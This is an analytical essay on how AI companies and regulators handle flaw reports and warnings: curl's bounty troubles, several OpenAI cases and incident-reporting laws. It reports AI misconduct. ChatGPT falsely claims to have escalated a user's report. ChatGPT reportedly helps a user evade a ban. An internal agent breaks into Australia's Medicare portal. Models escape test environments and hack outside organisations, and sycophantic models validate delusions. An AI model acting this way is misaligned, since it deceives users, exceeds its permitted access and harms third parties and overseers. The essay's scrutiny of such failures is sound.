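In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lags far behind software security. They proposed giving researchers a standard report form and agreed rules for testing, so that companies could reproduce and sort the reports more easily. They also proposed shared infrastructure for sending each report to every company it may concern, because jailbreaks and other flaws can carry over from one company's model to another's.

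Their proposal includes disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers who follow the rules. Testing a model's safeguards can break a company's terms of use, so without this protection a researcher may decide that reporting is not worth the risk. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI offered some form of protection, compared with 18% of those that did not. Companies that have thought about AI flaws seem fairly willing to offer it. But most AI companies have no such policy, and one company's promise would not bind another whose model has the same flaw.

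A shared system would need to limit who receives the details of an unrepaired flaw. If a coordinator sends them to 20 companies, one leak could help attackers everywhere. The coordinator could first tell each company which kinds of systems are affected, then release the full details only to those able to act on them.

### What is known about the outcomes

Companies disclose how much they spend on bug bounties more readily than how many of the reported flaws they fix. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only event on AI flaws, held in Tokyo in April 2025, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. It does not give how many flaws Google confirmed or fixed.

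By October 2025, Google had paid a little over $430,000 in total in bounties for AI flaws. If both figures count the same rewards, most of the money went to reports from that one event. This would suggest Google gets its best reports by inviting experts for a few days, and that the form open to everyone had brought in relatively little.

Many of the other known outcomes concern what a bounty covers rather than whether flaws were repaired. Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty in December 2018, the earliest mention of AI in any of the policies Piao and colleagues studied. Nubank, a bank, described reports on apps that use language models as "temporarily out of scope". Google and Microsoft first accepted reports about model extraction in 2023, seven years after researchers published such an attack. A researcher with evidence of that flaw in 2018 might have had no suitable programme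 to send it to, though companies may have accepted such reports under their general rules.

To measure how well AI bounties work, researchers would need each company to publish how many reports it received, how many it rejected at each step and how long fixes took. Companies could publish these figures without revealing the reported techniques. Much of this information is public for curl, but curl's flaws are in ordinary code rather than in an AI model.

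### Too many reports to read

Curl's experience shows how a reporting system can fail because it receives too many reports. During 2025, people increasingly used AI to write security reports, and many of these described flaws that did not exist. Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree.

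Curl closed its bounty on 1 February 2026 (January, according to LWN). In March the project returned to the reporting platform HackerOne, and the junk reports largely disappeared, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). But the rate of reports rose to about twice that of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at curl |
|---|---|
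| 1 February | The bounty closes |
| April | 15–16% of reports turn out to be real vulnerabilities |
| 14 May | 18 reports arrive within 24 hours |
| 1 July to 3 August | The project accepts no vulnerability reports |
| First week after reopening | Seven reports arrive, one of them a confirmed flaw of low severity |
| 14 October | Planned release with 22 security fixes, one for a flaw of high severity |

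The better reports created more work than the bad ones had. Only 15–16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, so the team read six or seven reports to find each one, then had to write a patch and an advisory for it. Some of the other reports identified ordinary bugs, which also took time to fix. Stenberg wrote in an email of 18 May 2026 that 18 reports would have been two months' worth two years earlier. By late May he was spending almost all of his working days on security reports.

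A backlog delays urgent reports along with the rest. Suppose a team can handle five reports a week but receives eight. After 12 weeks, 36 are waiting, and a new one will take about seven weeks to reach the front unless someone notices that it is urgent. The reporters' ratings may not help, since LWN quotes the complaint that "every report is labeled critical".

It is hard to say whether ending the payments improved the quality of curl's reports, because better AI models arrived at about the same time, and developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and other projects told Stenberg that they had seen a similar change. Google kept paying, but on 1 October 2026 it suspended most of its bounty for open-source software, which offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, because of a rise in automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug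 Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). About 84% of curl's reports were not vulnerabilities either, so without Google's numbers, nobody can tell how much the two programs differ.

In March, Google noticed AI-written reports with invented explanations, and others that identified real coding mistakes in places where they did little harm. It began to require stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for some minor flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). These changes did not prevent the suspension seven months later, which did not include Google's separate AI bounty. Another programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, also stopped taking new reports in 2026 because of the volume of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek.

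Curl stopped accepting reports for a while, and this did the project little visible harm. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's founder describes rested volunteers and progress on neglected work. He thought it unlikely that attackers had benefited but could not yet rule it out. In his weekly email of 8 August 2026, Stenberg adds that the rush of saved-up reports the team had feared in August did not come.

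But one report in the autumn revealed curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, and the team moved its end-of-October release about two weeks earlier to fix it. If that report had arrived in early July, the team might have left it unread for a month.

AI companies could face a worse version of this problem. Anyone can use a chatbot to produce thousands of disturbing conversations and submit them as flaws. A company can easily rerun them automatically, but someone still has to decide which answers are harmful and which were provoked by an unrealistic request. Requiring strict proof would reduce this work, but it would also turn away users who have suffered real harm and do not know how to reproduce the flaw.

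## Cases in which AI companies had a warning, and what they did

An AI company can receive a detailed warning early enough to act and still do little about it. Journalists, researchers and the Australian parliament have published enough about several cases from 2025 and 2026 to trace what happened to each warning. Nearly all of these cases concern OpenAI, but this doesn't show that other companies handle warnings better, because ChatGPT is the world's most popular chatbot and attracts much of the scrutiny.

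### Allan Brooks's report about ChatGPT

In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini (Fortune, 2025). Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI that January, later read the whole exchange of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks tried to report the episode.

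Brooks first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and it replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he doubted this, it claimed to have triggered a flag manually, and a few hours later it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't send a conversation to a human reviewer and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged one.

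A more trusting user would have stopped there, believing that OpenAI had the report. Adler mentions another distressed user, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police that April. Nobody knows how many other reports have ended this way, because there is no record of them outside the chat.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team.

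| What Brooks sent | What he got back |
|---|---|
| A formal report of severe psychological harm, with an offer of full transcripts | After some automated messages, instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered |
| A request to pass the report to the safety or legal team | A general message about AI errors, with advice to press thumbs-down on bad answers |
| More details and files of excerpts | Another reply that did not engage with the details |

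The second reply directed Brooks to the feedback button, where his report of psychological harm would have looked like any other complaint. Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, who receive an enormous number of questions and often aren't equipped to help users in crisis. But Brooks had already named the teams that should see his report, and forwarding it would have taken no expertise in mental health. Someone at OpenAI may have read the report carefully without telling him, though nothing in the replies suggested this.

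OpenAI also had software that might have detected the problem without a report. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a set of classifiers, programs that label chat patterns related to users' emotional well-being. Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages from ChatGPT to Brooks. More than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with him and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

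These percentages are striking, but a chatbot may also agree with nearly everything a sensible user writes. OpenAI would need to know how often the same labels appear in harmless chats before it could set a signal threshold. OpenAI had a possible method of detection, but there is no evidence that it was running these classifiers on live conversations in May 2025, so it can't be said to have seen their signal and ignored it.

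### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated systems flagged chats about gun violence.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed the account at the time, and that some had urged managers to alert the Canadian police. The managers decided against it. OpenAI said the chats had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, describes a similar rule. A small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts and may refer a case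 to the police if it finds an imminent threat.

Unlike Brooks's report, this warning reached people who understood it and had the authority to act. They banned the account, which is a sensible response to misuse of a product but does little to protect anyone from someone planning an attack. The ban also meant OpenAI could no longer monitor the attacker through that account. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting.

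The public evidence on the case varies in strength.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account and did not alert police before the attack | OpenAI's own statements |
| Some employees wanted to alert police | The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources |
| ChatGPT gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban | A Mother Jones investigation of the chats |
| OpenAI shares legal responsibility for the attack | Allegations in lawsuits |

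MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) summarizes both the Mother Jones investigation and the lawsuits. If the chats are as Mother Jones describes them, ChatGPT was helping a user get around the one measure OpenAI had taken. The Canadian government said the findings raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). The Mother Jones reporter was still trying to get answers from the company in late September.

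It is unclear whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Police already knew of the attacker from earlier visits to the family home over mental health concerns, so another tip might have changed nothing, or it might have led them to look at access to guns. The managers didn't know what would happen eight months later, so a fairer test of their decision is how many other users had written similar things and never hurt anyone, and only OpenAI could find that out.

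Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had since made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time before staff could consider the risk imminent. OpenAI also said that it would refer the same account under the new rules.

### How many people to report to the police

OpenAI published its first figure for law enforcement referrals on 30 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". That is a little over two a day worldwide, or about one for every five million of ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

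OpenAI gave no breakdown of its law enforcement referrals and no earlier figure to compare them with (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so the number can't show whether the rule change after Tumbler Ridge had much effect. Readers would also need to know how many flagged users OpenAI decided not to refer, and how often police found a real threat. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), which may include some of this information.

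In the same post, OpenAI said ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will respond more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. These measures affect many more people than referrals do, including historians and worried parents, but wrongly refusing to answer someone does far less harm than wrongly prompting a police visit.

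Lowering the threshold for referring users to the police would identify more attackers but also flag many more innocent people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a billion users are planning an attack. Software detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 100,000 people. If human reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and refer all 90 attackers, the police receive 1,090 names, 1,000 of which belong to innocent people.

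Whether that would be acceptable depends on what the police do once they have a person's name. Quietly checking whether the person owns guns is a small intrusion, but sending armed officers to the door of someone who was writing a crime novel could cause serious harm. People who expect such visits may also stop confiding in a chatbot that would have told them to seek help.

The numbers are far larger for suicidal users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is 1.35 million people a week, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. No police force could handle that many cases anyway, and a meeting between police and a person in crisis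 can end badly, as the death of the man who had tried to reach OpenAI's executives shows.

Privacy is a weaker argument against letting trained staff read dangerous chats because people at OpenAI already read some users' chats for other reasons. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to describe a project in which people read real ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Giving a user's name to the police, however, goes much further than reading a chat to improve a product.

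### Too few people to read the chats

A lower threshold for human review helps only if reviewers have time to read what the software flags. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the OpenAI team that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages is tiny and can't keep up with the disturbing content. If a chat about an imminent attack waits a week for review, it loses most of its value as a warning.

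The figures on suicidal users give a rough idea of the staff required. Spending two minutes on each of 1.35 million people would take 45,000 hours a week, or more than 1,100 full-time reviewers. OpenAI could afford them, though finding people willing to read such messages all day might be harder. Two minutes would also be too little for a conversation like Brooks's, where the danger built up over weeks and any single message could look harmless.

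Automated flags may achieve very little if no person reviews them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025 after months of exchanges with ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, they allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company never intervened. OpenAI has argued that users who suffered harm, including Raine, were breaching its terms of service. It has also expressed sympathy for the family and says the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026).

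If the allegation about the flags is correct, OpenAI's systems detected the risk. But the human review team that the company described that August handled threats to other people, and for users at risk of suicide the company relied on ChatGPT to recommend a crisis line. Even hundreds of flags on one account would therefore not have led to human review.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

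In June 2026 OpenAI itself had to give a warning, about one of its internal AI agents. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

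| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
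| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, which partly explains the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to explain, because the company knew by then that its agent had broken into a government computer and still took at least four weeks to tell the owner. Legal notification deadlines are meant to prevent this kind of delay.

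When OpenAI did write to Services Australia, it used an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and explained how a model had used it to read internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI was in effect reporting a break-in through a channel meant for reporting flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day, so the email went unread for almost 36 hours. They then spent several days confirming the flaw before senior officials heard about it. A phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have saved most of that time.

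In its email, OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, or had kept its access. It offered to brief the agency and provide supporting evidence.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed. His criticism is fair, but nine of the 92 days passed inside his own government. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

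### A planned test of parental alerts

Cases like these become public because something went wrong and a victim, a journalist or a parliament pursued it. If OpenAI's reviewers had called the police about another user and prevented an attack, neither the company nor the police would have had much reason to announce it. If support staff had passed an email like Brooks's to the right team, he would have had little to complain about. So nobody can work out from these cases what share of warnings AI companies ignore. Hindsight also distorts these cases, as it does the story of benfluorex.

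Other failures go uncounted because nobody connected the harm with the product. A British sign-maker called Jim was detained in a psychiatric hospital in April 2025 after weeks of intense conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. His doctors took months to make the connection. During that time the hospital let him keep using Grok, and presumably nobody counted his case as harm from a chatbot.

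A planned test avoids much of this, because the testers decide in advance what to try and can count both failures and successes. In 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested whether ChatGPT would warn parents about a child in danger. OpenAI had promised such alerts to parents who link their account to their child's. On 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17.

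Testers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, before and after the launch of ChatGPT's teen mode, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* and Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026).

| Accounts | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent | Discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders, for up to an hour | No alerts |
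| Accounts with weeks of chats on sensitive topics | Took part in the wider testing | Four alerts |
| Accounts registered to adults | Sent about 1,000 prompts over a week with signs that the user was a child, and later stated that the user was 13 | ChatGPT never switched them to teen mode |

On one new account, a tester wrote that she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper. On another, the tester wrote about making a plan to "end it". The parents' accounts received nothing in either case.

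The institute concluded that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, which fits the results. A company might design alerts this way deliberately, because one alarming sentence could be a joke or a song lyric, while weeks of similar messages are unlikely to be. But a teenager in an acute crisis may not have a long history, and parents who turn the alerts on would reasonably expect them to cover that situation.

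As another explanation, OpenAI disclosed after the tests that the alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. The delay could have caused some of the missing alerts on new accounts, particularly in the chats that lasted only 15 or 30 minutes. Fowler, who works with the institute, replies that the testers also saw failures well after those first hours. The two sides could easily settle this by linking new accounts, waiting two days and repeating the same conversations.

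If the testers had used 13 new accounts and each had the same chance of producing an alert, zero alerts would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 21%. The four alerts from older accounts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of those accounts should have produced one. The testers did not check how often parents get an alert about a harmless chat, so the test can't show whether OpenAI should lower the threshold, or by how much.

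ChatGPT's own replies got worse in some respects after the launch. Among answers that the institute's clinical reviewers thought should mention a crisis service, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But the chatbot encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often, and it refused sexual roleplay. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version. The institute's funders include companies whose products it tests, though it says they have no influence over its results.

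### Five reasons why warnings stall

The causes differ from case to case, and so do the remedies.

| Cause | Clearest example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the problem | Brooks's three messages | A named team that has to answer reports of serious harm |
| The warning goes to the wrong queue | The Medicare email | Direct contact with the agency's security staff |
| The threshold is too high | Tumbler Ridge | Criteria that don't require an imminent plan |
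| Acting would slow growth | Employees' warnings about security | Somebody outside the product team who can delay a release |
| No safe action is available | Users who are planning suicide | Better replies from the model itself |

A problem that no one is responsible for fixing can stall even when the company's own researchers have found it. In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT published troubling findings about heavy ChatGPT users. OpenAI's safety researchers considered nudging users to take breaks during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. The idea lapsed and resurfaced only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users, according to the New York Times article that appears on MIT Media Lab's page *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Also in March,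 executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, and the emails and the study together might have made a stronger case than either did alone.

OpenAI had a team of investigators at that time, who searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, according to the same article (republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Nobody was yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the delusion in Brooks's chats that May could have passed every check unnoticed.

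The conflict with growth is clearest in warnings from OpenAI's own staff. Months before its models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organizations in 2026, two employees emailed top executives that the security was inadequate. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Outside researchers had also found security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that other employees had raised concerns about the company's security even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

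These employees knew the systems and wrote directly to people who could have delayed the tests, so better reporting forms would not have helped them. Executives at a large company probably receive many warnings that turn out to be exaggerated, and those never reach the newspapers. Still, a release date is a poor reason to dismiss a warning, because it does not affect whether the warning is right.

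In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*. OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic conversations, and the company initially decided to go ahead anyway, Pulitzer Center reports. One member said that the council talked only to staff who already took such problems seriously, and that it had no idea where the rest of the company stood.

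Banning a suicidal person may cut them off from the only place where they talk about their suicidal thoughts, and calling the police may put them in danger. Changing the model's replies avoids both problems and applies to all users at once. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved the rate of safe replies by 52% in cases of potential harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm.

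An outside experiment also suggests that newer models handle delusions better. The Pulitzer Center reports that Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five models by simulating a vulnerable user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. Google said it couldn't fully assess the findings without seeing the prompts. It has since updated Gemini, and Nicholls thinks the new version is safer. xAI did not reply to a request for comment.

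OpenAI struggled to withdraw GPT-4o even after it had a safer model. When it first tried, users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested so fiercely that the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI finally withdrew it in February 2026, 11 months after its executives began receiving those emails.

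## Laws that require a report and laws that require a fix

OpenAI decided for itself whether to answer Allan Brooks, when to tell Australia about the Medicare breach and how long to keep GPT-4o on sale. The European Union and three American states have now passed laws that give AI companies less choice about whom to tell and how soon. Fewer of these rules let anyone force a company to change its product.

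### Who has to report what

| Law | What companies must report | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Providers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for most systems built on the provider's own model | Can order changes or a recall |
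| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Makers of the most powerful models | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office | Can demand information, recall a model and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | Harm on a catastrophic scale, injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Cannot order a change, but the attorney general can seek fines |
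| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time and, like the laws of California and New York, covers safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first for a state. Auditors could look for incidents that a company should have reported but did not, which an agency cannot find if it only reads the reports it receives.

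### Europe's strongest rules have barely started

Article 73 of the AI Act contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, but almost nobody has to comply with it yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the act to delay the high-risk rules (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment did not postpone Article 73 itself, but it postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the duty seems to cover no systems until those dates.

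Even then, under the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market on the starting date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could apparently keep using a CV-screening program from 2026 for years, and the maker would never have to report that the program had unlawfully rejected people.

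For the systems it does cover, Article 73 ties a report to a response more closely than any of the American laws. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The authority must then take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that these can include a recall.

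The amendment also gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to take measures by a set date, and impose daily penalties until it complies. The Office must publish such orders and name the company.

The French officials who wrote the staff note about Mediator in June 1999 had no right to an answer. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, however, the Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. Members of the public can also complain to the Office, but the four-month rule does not cover their complaints.

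A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people confide in it. A delusion like Brooks's would therefore reach the AI Office, if at all, through the separate duty on general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes that duty, which requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign a voluntary code of practice detailing this duty promise to report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. They must describe the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action.

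Signatories also agree to watch news stories, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, and to give users a clear way to report them. This could make the databases more useful, because somebody able to fix the product would have to read them. But companies may comply with the law in other ways.

### What California leaves out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and sets a high bar for what companies must report. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Losing control of a model, or having its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stolen, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

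Few of the failures described so far would meet these definitions. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, not more than 50, and nobody lost control of ChatGPT. Brooks suffered psychological harm. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal injured no one. Even if that breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California rather than Australia.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. California's SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The closest clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this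 "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

OpenAI itself has called for a stronger law (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

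The law requires little information about the incidents it does cover. The form must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident happened during the company's internal use of a model, but it need not include the model's version, the cause or what the company has done about it. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. Somebody in Brooks's position could send the state a report and again have no assurance that anyone would read it.

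The Office can forward a report to other agencies, but it cannot order a fix. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in that group. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't. The law can enforce a fix only indirectly. Large developers must publish a plan for handling critical incidents and can be fined for breaking it. A company that promises specific repairs in its plan therefore has to make them, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

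Employees get better treatment than the public. Large developers must let staff who manage these risks raise concerns anonymously, send them monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share the concerns with directors and officers every quarter. These rules would have given the OpenAI employees who warned executives about security a stronger claim to an answer, if their jobs and concerns fell within the law's definitions.

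### Filings that outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the California government knows how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, or whether any report led to action. The law exempts the reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) lists this secrecy among the law's limits, and adds that the law does not address disinformation or discrimination. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, accepts confidential reports from companies and the public but does not show how many have been filed.

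From January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary with anonymous, combined figures. The law does not require the summary to include the number of incidents that led to a fix. Publishing that number would be much less likely to help attackers than publishing details of unrepaired flaws.

The number of reports companies have filed with the AI Office is not public either. The first known enforcement under the European rules followed public disclosures, although confidential reports may have played a part. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about the summer's hacks. The Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Its requests to AI companies cover security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

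Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

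The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both hacks happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption does cover them, Europe's regulator can't use its power to order changes in response to some of the most worrying failures known so far.

### How a robotaxi recall works

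American road safety law goes further than any AI law now in use. Manufacturers have had to report safety defects since 1974, and a law passed in 2000 added regular reports on injuries, deaths and possible defects, as Gailmard and colleagues recount. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall, and the manufacturer must then repair the defect for free. Since 2021 the agency has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The most urgent reports were due within one day until 2025, when the agency extended the deadline to five days.

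A recall by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows how this works when the product is software. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs out, although Texas and Georgia, like other states, require drivers to stop for them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car in Atlanta drives around a stopped school bus while children are getting off |
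| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a news report with video |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating the software in its cars |
| 20 November | The school district in Austin complains to Waymo of 19 violations there since the start of the school year |
| 1 December | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 3 December | NHTSA sends Waymo detailed questions |
| 5 December | Waymo announces that it will file a recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
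| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opens its own inquiry |

Waymo updated its whole fleet eight weeks after the Atlanta video, much faster than a typical drug withdrawal. The company controls every car, so it could carry out the recall by having the cars download an update, then completing the paperwork. We can't tell how much of the speed was due to NHTSA, because video of its cars endangering children also gave Waymo a reason to act quickly.

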